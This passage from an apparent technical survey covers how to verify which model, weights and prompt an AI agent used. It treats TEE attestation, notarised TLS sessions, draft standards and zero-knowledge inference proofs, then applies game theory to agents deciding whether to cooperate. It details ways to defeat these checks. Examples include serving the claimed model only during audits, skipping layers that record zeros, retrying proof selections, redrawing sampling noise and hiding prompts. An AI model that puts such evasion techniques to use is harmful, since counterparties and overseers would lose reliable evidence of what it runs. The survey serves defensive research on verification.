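In the OpenClaw experiments, the agent called GPT-5.1 through an outside API, and the content check reached Llama Guard through OpenRouter. The signed report shows that the wrapper requested a verdict and processed the reply, but not that Llama Guard produced the verdict. If a company handling the request had substituted a cheaper model, the report would have looked the same. Jin, Duan and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust the outside services.

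Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that a router forwarding requests handles the full text of both the request and the reply, so it could alter either one, for example by changing a command in the reply before the agent executes it. Their router, AEGIS, handles the text inside a TEE and forwards it unchanged, only to destinations fixed in the measured image. It adds about 6 milliseconds per request. The trusted part has only 851 lines of code, few enough for a client to have an AI system review them. When Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of the router's security rules, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten. AEGIS assumes the provider and its model are honest.

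A provider can also add text after the request arrives. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signed record with a hash of the request the client sent and an optional second hash of the version the provider says it executed. Companies that change the request in transit can sign their changes. The second hash would commit the provider to a claim about what the model read. Guan states that the record cannot prove that there were no hidden prompts or identify the weights, since a dishonest provider can sign a false claim.

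### Notarised web sessions

An operator can also prove what it sent to a provider without running its agent in a TEE. Ordinary web encryption, TLS, lets a client confirm that it is talking to the right server, but doesn't let it prove to anyone else what was exchanged. The client and server share the same secret keys, so the client could invent a reply and encrypt it just as the server would.

TLSNotary divides the client's role between the operator's machine and a second party, the notary. Neither can complete the session alone, and only the operator's machine can read the text. Afterwards the notary signs a commitment to the transcript. The operator can then reveal chosen parts of it, and anyone who trusts the notary can check them. The server needs no changes because it handles the session as an ordinary connection. According to *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024), the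 party that wants the evidence can take the notary's place. It would then not have to trust a third party, but it would have to take part in every call to the model.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a related technique, zkTLS, which uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a server's reply contained certain data without revealing the rest. The client knows the session keys and could invent a reply, so such a scheme still needs a notary or another witness.

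*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) applies notarised sessions to agents. It cites developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. In its framework, an operator publishes an identity document containing the model's name, the provider's address, the notary's public key, and the hashes of the code that writes requests and reads replies. A verifier checks the notary's signature, confirms that the request fits the published code, and compares the agent's output with the provider's reply.

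Grigor and colleagues compared how long a 500-byte request and a 1,000-byte reply took in a notarised session, in a direct call, and through a TEE proxy, which is a relay in trusted hardware that attests the messages it forwards.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Notarised, 1st message | Notarised, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
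| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |

The overhead depends on the length of the text, not the size of the model, and it grows during a conversation because each request repeats everything said so far. The largest sessions in these tests carried 64 KB in each direction, too little for a prompt like the 102,000-character capture of Claude Opus 4.6. Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent that notarises its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. A decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 through a TEE proxy. They accepted the delay because a proxy would handle the agent's prompt and API password in readable form, while a notary learns neither.

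Operators can hide parts of a transcript to protect the API password, but they can also hide instructions this way. To confirm that no private paragraph follows the published prompt, a verifier has to see the entire message sent to the model. An operator might also query the model ten times and present the session it likes best. A measured program that queries the model only once per message would prevent this, although the operator could still withhold the reply.

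Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not stop an operator from presenting an old proof as new. The counterparty can prevent this by including a nonce in its message. Since that message becomes part of the request, a transcript containing the nonce cannot be older than the conversation.

### One agent through the five links

Suppose two firms' agents agree to share the cost of an order. The first firm publishes its agent's code and system prompt, which tells the model to pay half of any order it accepts, and names the dated version of the hosted model it uses. The second firm wants to verify these claims before committing money. The table shows what it can establish if the first firm runs the code in a TEE at a cloud company, and what it can establish if the first firm instead runs the code on an ordinary machine and notarises its calls to the model provider.

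| Link | Agent's code in a TEE | Notarised calls from an ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|
| The disclosed prompt is in the input | Observed as far as the provider's server. Claimed that the provider adds nothing. | The same, if the firm reveals the whole message. |
| The named weights are loaded | Claimed | Claimed |
| The settings are as stated | Observed for settings in the request, such as temperature. Claimed for precision, chat template and filters. | The same, if the firm reveals those settings. |
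| The answer came from that computation | Observed from the provider's reply to the agent's payment. Claimed for how the provider produced the reply. | Observed for the reply. The second firm must compare the payment with it. |
| All of this holds now | Observed for the code and request, with a nonce. Claimed for the weights and the provider's settings. | Observed for the request, if it contains the nonce. Claimed for the weights and the provider's settings. |

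When the code runs in a TEE, the first firm cannot easily lie about its prompt, its request or what it did with the reply, except through the attacks on attestation already described. The remaining claims depend on the provider. If the provider served a cheaper model under the same name, both firms would be misled, and the attestation and the notary's signature would still be valid.

The second firm might accept this risk, since a large provider has no stake in one order. The provider could still substitute a cheaper model to save money, though, and that model may be worse at following the prompt. If an open-weight model is good enough for the job, the first firm can run it in the same TEE, so that the weights and settings are observed too.

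### Proposed standards

For a closed model, evidence about the weights has to come from the provider. The Internet-Draft *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that providers sign each output together with hashes of the weights and the request. A separate record would connect the signing key to a deployment and its hardware attestation, because the signature alone would be only an unverified claim.

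Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a similar receipt for models that run inside TEEs. The receipt's signature does not show that the signing key belongs to a TEE, so the verifier has to check that separately. Otherwise, an operator could present a receipt from one machine with the attestation of another. The implementation worked on three cloud platforms, including one with a GPU in confidential mode.

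Other drafts concern the agent itself. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) defines fields for the hash of an agent's model, its capabilities and the services it may call, but leaves prompts to a possible later extension. If the model is behind a cloud API, the agent supplies only an identifier, which the verifier matches against a statement from the provider. *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) would have agents prove which model and policy they are running each time they make an important decision. Damodaran concedes that this version does not detect weights replaced after the agent has enrolled. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) would tie signed records of an agent's actions to evidence from the hardware.

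All five are individual proposals, not adopted standards. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them. The versions described here, except Sokolov's, expired between August and October 2026.

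## Cryptographic proofs that a committed model and prompt gave the answer

When an agent calls another company's model, its operator can prove what it sent, but the weights that produced the reply remain a claim. A cryptographic proof can cover the weights too, and the reader does not have to trust the provider or a chip vendor. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives the statement to prove as

y = F(W, x, r)

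where x is the prompt, y the answer and r a random seed that the server did not choose. W stands for the weights, which the provider has fixed in advance with a public commitment, and F for the procedure that runs the model. The proof shows that the committed weights give y. If it is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about them. Unlike an activation fingerprint, it lets somebody without the weights do the checking.

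### How a long computation gets a short proof

Many proof systems use sumcheck, a method that reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single number. Suppose the provider has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 4 and wants to prove that they add up to 14. It treats them as the values of the function f(a, b) = 3 − a + 2b when a and b are each 0 or 1.

1. The provider adds f(a, 0) and f(a, 1) and sends the result, 8 − 2a. The verifier checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 8 and 6, add up to 14. The verifier then picks a random a, say 10, where the formula gives −12.
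2. The provider sends f(10, b), which is −7 + 2b. Its values at b = 0 and b = 1 are −7 and −5, which add up to −12 as they should. The verifier picks a random b, say 4, where the formula gives 1.
3. The provider opens its commitment to show that f(10, 4) really is 1.

A provider that claimed a total of 15 would have to send a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly be wrong at the random a. The provider would then have to defend another false number in step 2, and opening the commitment would reveal the error. Solberg's system draws these random numbers from about 2^124 possibilities. Each step halves the quantity of numbers left to add, so a billion numbers need only about 30 steps.

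Matrix multiplications consist of such sums. Rounding and softmax (the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities) do not, so provers check those against lookup tables. The provider doesn't need a live verifier if it hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the hash as the next random number. To hide the weights, it mixes in random masking numbers. Sable leaves out the masking, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of Sable's proofs would leak a closed model's weights.

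### The cost of proving

ZKML, a 2024 system that Daniel Kang helped develop, took an hour to prove one run of GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. The table gives proving times for later systems, but the runs differ in length and hardware, so the times show only a rough trend.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | 3,652 s on 128 virtual CPUs | Song |
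| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 s on one A100 GPU | Song |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 21.8 s | Song |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | Solberg |

In December 2025, Grigor and colleagues still thought that cryptographic proofs suited an agent's local tools and smaller models, not its central large model. Two months later, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposed a faster check with weaker guarantees. It runs the model under secure multi-party computation, in which several machines compute on data that none of them can read. On one pass of Llama-2-7B, it was 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method.

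In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which its Frontier Red Team built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and the commitment can then be reused for about 16 million requests. The only earlier system to prove Maverick's inference took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

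FlashProve still needs 71 to 93 times the GPU time that ordinary serving takes to read the same text, so providers are unlikely to use it on every chat message. But the price is small for a single important deal. Solberg estimates that a Sable proof of a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices.

According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the model's most likely next token after the given text. An optional policy checks every token of a reply, but applies a looser standard than requiring each to be the most likely. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that somebody has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. The FlashProve team proved the protocol's security in the proof-checking language Lean, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

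### The integer stand-in

Besides the computation that proving requires, the other obstacle is arithmetic. A proof needs a function with exactly one correct result, but the rounded arithmetic used in ordinary serving gives results that vary with the batch and the hardware. All the systems above therefore prove the computation of an integer version of the model, which approximates the original and does not always produce the same words.

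Solberg found that Sable's integer function and the usual 16-bit model gave the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia texts. FlashProve's integer model matched the 16-bit one at 93.2% and 90.6% of positions in two sets of texts. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reports 84.8 to 84.9% agreement over 334,705 positions for a third system. Many mismatches are probably near-ties where either token would be acceptable, since Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on school mathematics and within 1.6 on a broad knowledge test.

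A provider can serve the integer model itself, so that the proof covers the answer people receive, but earlier tests of the original model then apply only approximately. A counterparty who cares how reliably the model keeps its agreements should look for tests of the integer version, because average scores are a poor measure of that. Alternatively, the provider can keep serving the original model and prove only the answers on which the two versions agree. It then cannot prove some honest answers, and these failures leak information because they depend on the model's hidden internal numbers.

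### How FlashProve-Next records and checks ordinary serving

FlashProve-Next, Song's independent project from November 2026, drops the integer stand-in. The provider serves the model as usual and afterwards proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation were correct to within rounding error.

1. The provider publishes one hash, called the model_id. It commits the provider to the weights as deployed, their number formats, the chat template, any hidden prompts, the sampling rule, a secret key that generates the sampling noise, and the rounding error allowed for each operation. A one-time proof shows that the provider formed the commitment to the weights and settings correctly.
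2. A client sends a request with a nonce. The server answers normally, while added code records the inputs and outputs of the matrix multiplications and attention steps.
3. Once the answer is complete, the provider commits to the recorded numbers. A hash of that commitment, the request and the answer decides which blocks and which generated tokens to check. A block is roughly one matrix multiplication or attention step for one token, and the more compute a block takes, the likelier the hash is to pick it.
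4. For each chosen block, the provider proves that the committed weights turn the recorded input into the recorded output, within the allowed error. For each chosen token, it proves that the sampling rule and noise could have produced that token.
5. Anyone who has the model_id, the request, the answer and the proof can check it on an ordinary processor.

Each check starts from the server's own recorded input, so rounding errors don't build up from one block to the next. Song tested the tolerances on five models and found no false alarms in 1.85 million matrix and expert blocks or in 1.96 million rows from other operations. The default settings of PyTorch, a common software library, broke the rounding limits when the server processed long prompts, with errors up to 39 times too large, so an honest provider that kept those settings would fail. Changing them reduced throughput by 1.2 to 2.7%.

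Checking blocks separately also opened a loophole. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so a provider could skip a layer, record zeros for its input and output, and pass. In one test, this saved 38% of the compute while only about 0.01% of the work looked wrong. To prevent this, Song traces each block back through the blocks that fed it, up to three steps, and counts it as bad if any of those is bad.

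### How many samples are enough

Suppose half of the computation is bad. A random sample misses the bad half with probability 1/2, so 105 samples all miss it with probability 2^−105. The provider can try more than once, however. It computes the selecting hash itself, so it can change a random number in its commitment and get a new selection, and repeat this until one happens to miss the bad work. Song allows for 2^64 attempts, which would take about 585 years at a billion a second. They raise the chance of success to at most

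2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41

and the remaining error budget, up to a total of 2^−40, covers other ways in which the proof could fail.

A system that checks only a few samples is not secure if the prover can retry until it gets a favourable selection. Lim and Yong proved 5 of the 163 blocks of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and in their own attack, finding such a selection took 12.5 milliseconds. Their system therefore needs random numbers from an outside source, and they do not claim that proving a few blocks verifies the whole answer.

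FlashProve-Next draws 105 samples from each of three pools, 315 in total. The pools cover reading the input, generating the answer, and choosing each token. Without separate pools, a provider could generate the whole answer with a cheap model and still pass when the prompt was long, because generation would be a small share of the total compute. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, that share is only about 5%. A stricter threshold needs more samples.

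| Share of bad work that the proof rules out | Samples per pool | Samples in all | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more (default) | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% or more | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% or more | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% or more | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

The client can reduce the number of samples needed by supplying a random seed after the provider has committed to its record. The provider then can't try selections in private, so Song allows for only 2^30 attempts and accepts an error of 2^−20. This takes 51 samples per pool, or 153 in all. A counterparty can supply the seed itself, but anyone who sees the proof later has to trust that the seed came after the commitment.

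### One changed word

The default threshold is a serious weakness for someone dealing with an agent, because a provider can skip or fake just under half of the work in each pool, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song chose this level because common ways of saving money are coarse. For example, sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every block bad.

A provider may cheat to change one decision rather than to save money. Suppose it runs the model honestly, generates 200 tokens, and changes one so that the reply promises less than the original. The 105 samples include the changed token about 41% of the time, and when they do, the provider can retry with a new selection. Song states that the system does not protect against small changes like this. A provider could also keep the model's output unedited and redraw the server's part of the random noise until the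 model gives the answer the provider wants. If the model breaks its agreement once in a hundred runs, this takes about a hundred attempts.

An operator that runs its own server can use either trick, but one that rents the model can't, because only the provider can make a proof and the proof covers the exact reply. The counterparty can limit the damage by asking for the decision in a separate, single-token reply. The pool then contains only that token and the end marker, so altering one reaches the 50% threshold. This works only if the model does no hidden reasoning first, since hidden tokens count too, but the token count returned with the reply would show whether it did. Sable avoids both problems because its proof covers every generated token and takes the sampling seed from the client's nonce.

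### Measured costs and admitted shortcuts

Song has run complete proofs only on small models.

| Model and setup | Samples | GPU proving time | Proof size | Checking time on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, no outside seed, RTX 4070 Ti Super | 315 | 3,752 s | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, outside seed, RTX 6000D | 153 | 450 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B, trial settings, RTX 6000D | 6 | 160 s | 8 MiB | 7.2 s |

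A separate verifier checked a proof in 10.1 milliseconds, but Song measured this on a tiny test computation, and that verifier cannot yet handle a complete reply. With preparation included, the 153-sample run took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as generating the answer. Song therefore suggests that a provider commit to its record of every reply but prove only about 1% of them, which would roughly double its total compute. Recording also reduced throughput by 1 to 13% for Qwen3-4B. In a test with 12 samples, the verifier accepted an honest reply and rejected 13 forged ones, including replies from a more coarsely rounded model, a model with skipped layers and a changed hidden prompt.

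The guarantee doesn't cover some shortcuts that save a lot of compute. In long texts, most earlier tokens have almost no influence on the next one, and ignoring them changes the result by less than the rounding error. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a provider that knew which tokens to ignore could skip 34 to 55% of the compute for texts of 16,384 to 32,768 tokens. Recording one extra number per attention calculation reduced this to between 19 and 37%. These are upper limits, since a real provider would have to guess which tokens matter. Song also describes erasing the model's internal record of the earlier text partway through its layers. This could save about 70% of the work of reading the input, but nobody has measured how it affects the quality of the answers.

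### What a committed hidden prompt shows

The model_id also commits to any hidden prompt that the provider adds. Every proof opens this part of the commitment in full, in zero knowledge, and checks that the model's input contains the committed text. This check doesn't depend on sampling, so it catches a swapped prompt every time.

Two proofs with the same model_id therefore show that the hidden prompt was the same both times, without revealing its text. If the model_id changes, the reader can't tell whether the provider edited one sentence of the prompt or replaced the whole model, because Song deliberately makes the two kinds of update look alike. Test results for the old model_id don't automatically apply to the new one.

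The provider has to open the commitment to let others read the prompt. In FlashProve-Next, the same hash also covers the sampling key, which anyone could use to predict the noise behind later answers. The provider would need to change the key before publishing the old prompt, or prove separately that the published text is the committed one. If the prompt had its own commitment, the provider could open only that one.

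An agent's operator usually sends its own system prompt in the request, where it is not hidden. In the example of two firms sharing an order, the first firm could give the second its request, the reply and the provider's proof. The second firm could read the first firm's prompt and check that the provider added only its usual committed text. With attestation or notarised sessions, that last point remains only a claim. But the first firm would also have to reveal its private notes, as it would with a signed receipt. *NanoZK* (2026) describes proofs that can hide the user's input from the verifier, although not from the provider. That would protect the notes, but the second firm could no longer rule out a line in the hidden input that cancels the published prompt.

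As with an attested hash, a provider can commit to the wrong weights. Song describes the Hollow-LLM attack (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026), which fills a large model's structure with zeros or other trivial numbers. This removes most of the computation but leaves every proof valid. For open weights, Sable lets anyone recompute the commitment from the published files. For closed weights, the reader again depends on an evaluator who tested the model under the same model_id.

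### Proofs that cover tool calls

An agent's decision may also depend on what its tools return, such as a web page or the output of a program. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to these steps to guard against a provider that runs both the model and its tools and could invent a search result to steer the agent.

zkAgent proves the whole path from the input tokens to the chosen output. For each tool result, it adds a proof of where the result came from. If the tool is a web service, this is a zkTLS proof about the encrypted session. If the tool is a program, zkAgent uses a zkVM, which proves that the program ran correctly. One final proof then covers the entire transcript.

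Earlier systems proved one token at a time. Wang and colleagues prove the whole transcript at once. This works because each token's computation depends only on the tokens before it, so a single pass over the finished transcript repeats every step the model took while writing it. On GPT-2 with a 512-token transcript, proving took 0.40 seconds per token, or about 205 seconds in all, which is 767 times faster than zkGPT. Checking the proof took 0.42 seconds, versus more than an hour for zkGPT. For one real run of a coding assistant, proving took 99.74 seconds and checking took 0.28 seconds.

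*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) objects that proving takes minutes, which is too slow for a personal assistant that must answer within a second, and that few users have the GPUs for it. Neither point matters much for a large payment, which can wait two minutes while a provider does the proving. A stronger objection is that a proof shows only that the model computed its answer correctly, and the answer may still be false. Proofs about tools have the same limit, since a zkTLS proof can show that a supplier's website displayed a price, but the price may be out of date.

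As with notarised sessions, an operator could run the model several times and prove only the run it likes best. The counterparty can prevent this by supplying the sampling seed after the operator has committed to the other inputs. Then, if the tools return the same results each time, an exactly defined model can produce only one transcript.

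## What verification changes for a conditional cooperator

A model name, a statistical audit and a cryptographic proof are all evidence about how likely an operator's claim about its agent is to be true. Anyone deciding whether to cooperate with the agent also has to consider how the claimed agent behaves and what each outcome is worth.

### When cooperating pays

Take a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual letters for the payoffs. T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector, with T > R > P > S. A verifier has read an operator's claim and must now cooperate or defect. As in program games, the agent can learn something about the program it faces and respond to it. Three probabilities matter:

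- p is the probability that the claim is true.
- a is the probability that the claimed agent cooperates with a conditional cooperator.
- b is the probability that the claimed agent cooperates with a defector.

(Here a and b are probabilities, unlike the payoffs with those letters in Tennenholtz's game.) Assume that an agent with a false claim always defects. A verifier who cooperates gets R with probability pa and S otherwise, which averages S + pa(R − S). A verifier who defects gets T with probability pb and P otherwise, which averages P + pb(T − P). Cooperating pays if the first average is at least as large as the second:

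p[a(R − S) − b(T − P)] ≥ P − S

Checking the claim can raise p. It leaves a and b untouched, because they describe how the claimed agent behaves.

With payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the condition becomes p(3a − 4b) ≥ 1. The values of a and b in the table are illustrative, not measurements of any agent.

| a | b | 3a − 4b | Smallest p at which cooperating pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
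| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | none |

The agent in the last row cooperates twice as often with conditional cooperators as with defectors. Even so, a verifier who is certain of the claim earns 1.8 on average by cooperating and 2.2 by defecting, so no proof of the claim makes it worth cooperating with this agent.

If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by v, the condition simplifies to p(a − b) ≥ c/v. It then depends on a and b only through their difference, which measures how differently the agent treats cooperators and defectors. *Translucent Players* (2014) derives a condition of the same form for players who may notice each other's deviations. If the other player cooperates with probability β and detects a deviation with probability α, cooperation can be an equilibrium when αβ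 is at least c/v. In that model a is β and b is β(1 − α), so a − b is αβ.

The assumption that a false claim means defection fits dishonest operators better than careless ones. Suppose the provider swaps in a cheaper model without the operator's knowledge, and the agent cooperates with conditional cooperators 70% of the time and with defectors 20% of the time. For this agent, 3a − 4b is 1.3, so cooperating would be better than defecting even if the claim were certainly false. The checks are most useful when the operator might be lying on purpose.

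### What a passed audit does to p

Bayes' rule gives the new probability after a passed audit. If f is the false-alarm rate and w is the power, the verifier should move from p to

p′ = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − w)]

Suppose, again for illustration, that the verifier starts at 0.30 and the audit has a false-alarm rate of 0.05. A pass raises the probability to 0.37 if the power is 0.3 and to 0.80 if the power is 0.9. For the agent with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, which requires a p of 0.43, the verifier would defect whether the agent passed or failed the weaker audit. A pass changes the decision only if the audit's power is at least about 0.47.

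With the same numbers, a verifier without a check defects and earns 1.12 on average. With the strong audit, the verifier cooperates after a pass, defects after a failure, and earns 1.42 on average. The strong audit is therefore worth up to 0.30, while the weak audit is worth nothing. A perfect check would be worth 0.39.

Two weak audits would take the verifier from 0.30 to 0.44, just past the threshold, but only if their errors were independent. A substitute model similar enough to the named one to pass the first audit will probably pass a second of the same kind, so repeating an audit often adds less than the formula implies. The errors are closer to independent when the audits use different kinds of evidence, such as a behavioural test of the prompt and an attestation of the code.

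### Swaps made only when it matters

A dishonest operator does best by running the claimed agent during every audit and replacing it only in the game. It then passes as often as an honest operator, 95% of the time in the example. The audit's power equals its false-alarm rate, so under Bayes' rule p stays at 0.30 however many audits the agent passes. Anyone who treats the passes as evidence and cooperates does worse than someone who ignores them.

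Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their terms, a player has undetectable deviations if it can replace any program it might submit with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player likes. If both players can do this, the program game's pure-strategy equilibria produce exactly the outcomes of the original game's pure equilibria, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. They give black-box testing as an example, because it deters cheating only if a program cannot distinguish a test from the real interaction.

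Some of their programs use a rule much like the payoff condition. Such a program cooperates if it assigns enough probability to opponents with which it would cooperate, and a "caution" setting determines the threshold. The link they found between transparency and cooperation held at every caution level they tried, except in narrow ranges where transparency was low.

Evidence about an endpoint's average behaviour cannot rule out model swaps on selected requests. If an operator replaces the model only on the 1% of requests that concern payments, the endpoint serves the named model 99% of the time, but a counterparty in a payment deal never interacts with that model.

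Evidence about the individual answer avoids the problem, because what the operator ran at other times does not matter, but the evidence has to arrive in time. With an attested connection, the verifier learns what is running before either side moves. A proof of one answer can come only after the answer exists, which is too late if both sides must act at once. The two firms could have a third party hold both payments until the proofs have passed, or exchange commitments to their moves and reveal them together.

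Letting one side move first does not solve the dilemma on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer who receives help first has no reason to return it, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

Without evidence for each answer, the verifier can try to make the real game look like the tests. It could negotiate the same deal 20 times under its own name, then choose at random which negotiation counts. An operator that swaps the model in only one of the 20 has a 5% chance of affecting the real deal. This works when the decision is itself a reply, such as accepting a price, but not when it is a payment that the operator could withhold later.

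### Learning how the claimed agent behaves

Even if a proof settles that the disclosed prompt and the named weights are in use, the verifier still has to find a and b. A system prompt resembles a declared intention, and the encyclopedia's entry raises the question of why anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention that it would gain by ignoring. The philosopher Peter Danielson treats the player as an algorithm that other programs can read and execute. A language agent only partly fits that description, because its code is fixed but its model follows the prompt only some of the time.

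*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) reports how nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. When the prompt said nothing about the other player, eight of the nine defected essentially every time, and GPT-4o chose roughly at random. The researchers then told each model its similarity to the other player, from 0 to 100%. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity score of 80%, but never at higher scores.

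A swap between GPT 5.4 mini and one of those six models could therefore change an agent's cooperation rate from 1 to 0, even with an identical prompt. Kundu and colleagues took only ten samples per decision, but that is enough to show a difference that large.

The experiments also suggest one way b could be high. When told that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini and Claude still treated it as a reason to cooperate. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. A defector can display a meaningless score as easily as a cooperator can, so an agent that responds to such scores treats the two alike. Kundu and colleagues therefore warn against using unverifiable signals in deployed systems.

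If the weights are public, the verifier can load them with the disclosed prompt and estimate a and b in tests that the operator does not see and cannot intervene in. A small number of runs leaves the required p uncertain. If the agent cooperates in 9 of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for a runs from about 0.55 to almost 1, so with b at 0.1, the required p could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.79. If it cooperates in 900 of 1,000 runs, the range for the required p narrows to between 0.42 and 0.45.

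If the weights are secret, their hash gives no information about a and b, and without some limits on a and b, no value of p justifies cooperating. To estimate those limits, the verifier can question the agent if the operator allows it, or rely on someone else's tests of the model with that hash.

### Test results tied to an attested model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to connect such tests to later answers without the provider revealing its weights or the auditor revealing its test questions, even to each other.

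1. The provider may first round the model to a lower precision inside a TEE, the isolated part of a chip. The TEE signs the hashes of both versions, so outsiders can confirm that the small one came from the large one.
2. The provider and the auditor load the encrypted weights, test code and questions into a new TEE. It runs the tests and signs a statement that links the hashes of all three to the score. The statement goes into a public transparency log.
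3. A TEE that serves users fetches this statement, hashes the weights the provider loads, and stops if the hashes differ. With each answer it signs a record that covers the model, the audit score, the prompt and the answer.

The researchers ran standard tests of knowledge, summarising and toxicity. For a conditional cooperator, the useful scores would be a and b, measured with the agent's system prompt in place and in the kind of deal the counterparty expects. The signed statement would also have to include the hash of that prompt, since the same weights may cooperate at a different rate under another prompt.

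The prototype served a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on processors without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit model on a GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of the difference came from the lack of a GPU. The TEE itself roughly doubled the cost, and confidential GPUs now run much closer to normal speed. On the knowledge test, the 4-bit model answered 51.4% of questions correctly and the 16-bit model 58.9%.

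Schnabl and colleagues designed the first step so that a provider could deploy the full model based on an audit of the rounded one. The rounded model's cooperation rate is a doubtful guide to the full model's. A counterparty whose decision depends on whether b is 0.1 or 0.3 should want the audit to cover the version that will answer. Keeping the audit questions secret makes it harder for a model to recognise the test, but a real deal may still look different from any of them.

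A developer can also reduce the uncertainty about a and b by moving the decision out of the model. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write strategies as Python programs, and the two sides exchange the code before play. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* also tests whether a model can predict how cooperatively a program will act, using a benchmark of more than 230 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent could use its model to negotiate and leave the final choice to a few lines of code. If the code always cooperates with a verified cooperator and never with a defector, a is 1 and b is 0, and a p of 0.33 is enough. The verifier then needs evidence about the code more than about the weights.

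### How often to check

The prior of 0.30 treated the share of false claims as fixed, but operators lie more when they expect nobody to check, and verifiers check less when they expect few lies. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example. Alice has $100,000 and considers letting an AI from the company Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. With no way to check, Alice expects to be cheated and keeps her money in the bank.

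Now suppose Bobble shares the code, and Alice can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do. If she always checked, Bobble would never cheat and the checks would be a waste of money, but if she never checked, Bobble would always cheat. In the equilibrium where they do business, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice checks with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly otherwise. A 7% risk of losing $100,000 is an expected loss of $7,000, the same as the cost of the check, so Alice is indifferent between checking and trusting. Bobble is indifferent too, because cheating earns it $150,000 one time in six, an average of $25,000, which is what it earns by cooperating.

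Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000, compared with no deal. A cheaper check would make Bobble cheat less often without changing how often Alice checks. If it cost only $1,000, Bobble would cheat 1% of the time. Some cheating remains as long as the check costs anything. There is also a second equilibrium in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice declines the deal without checking, so a cheap check may go unused.

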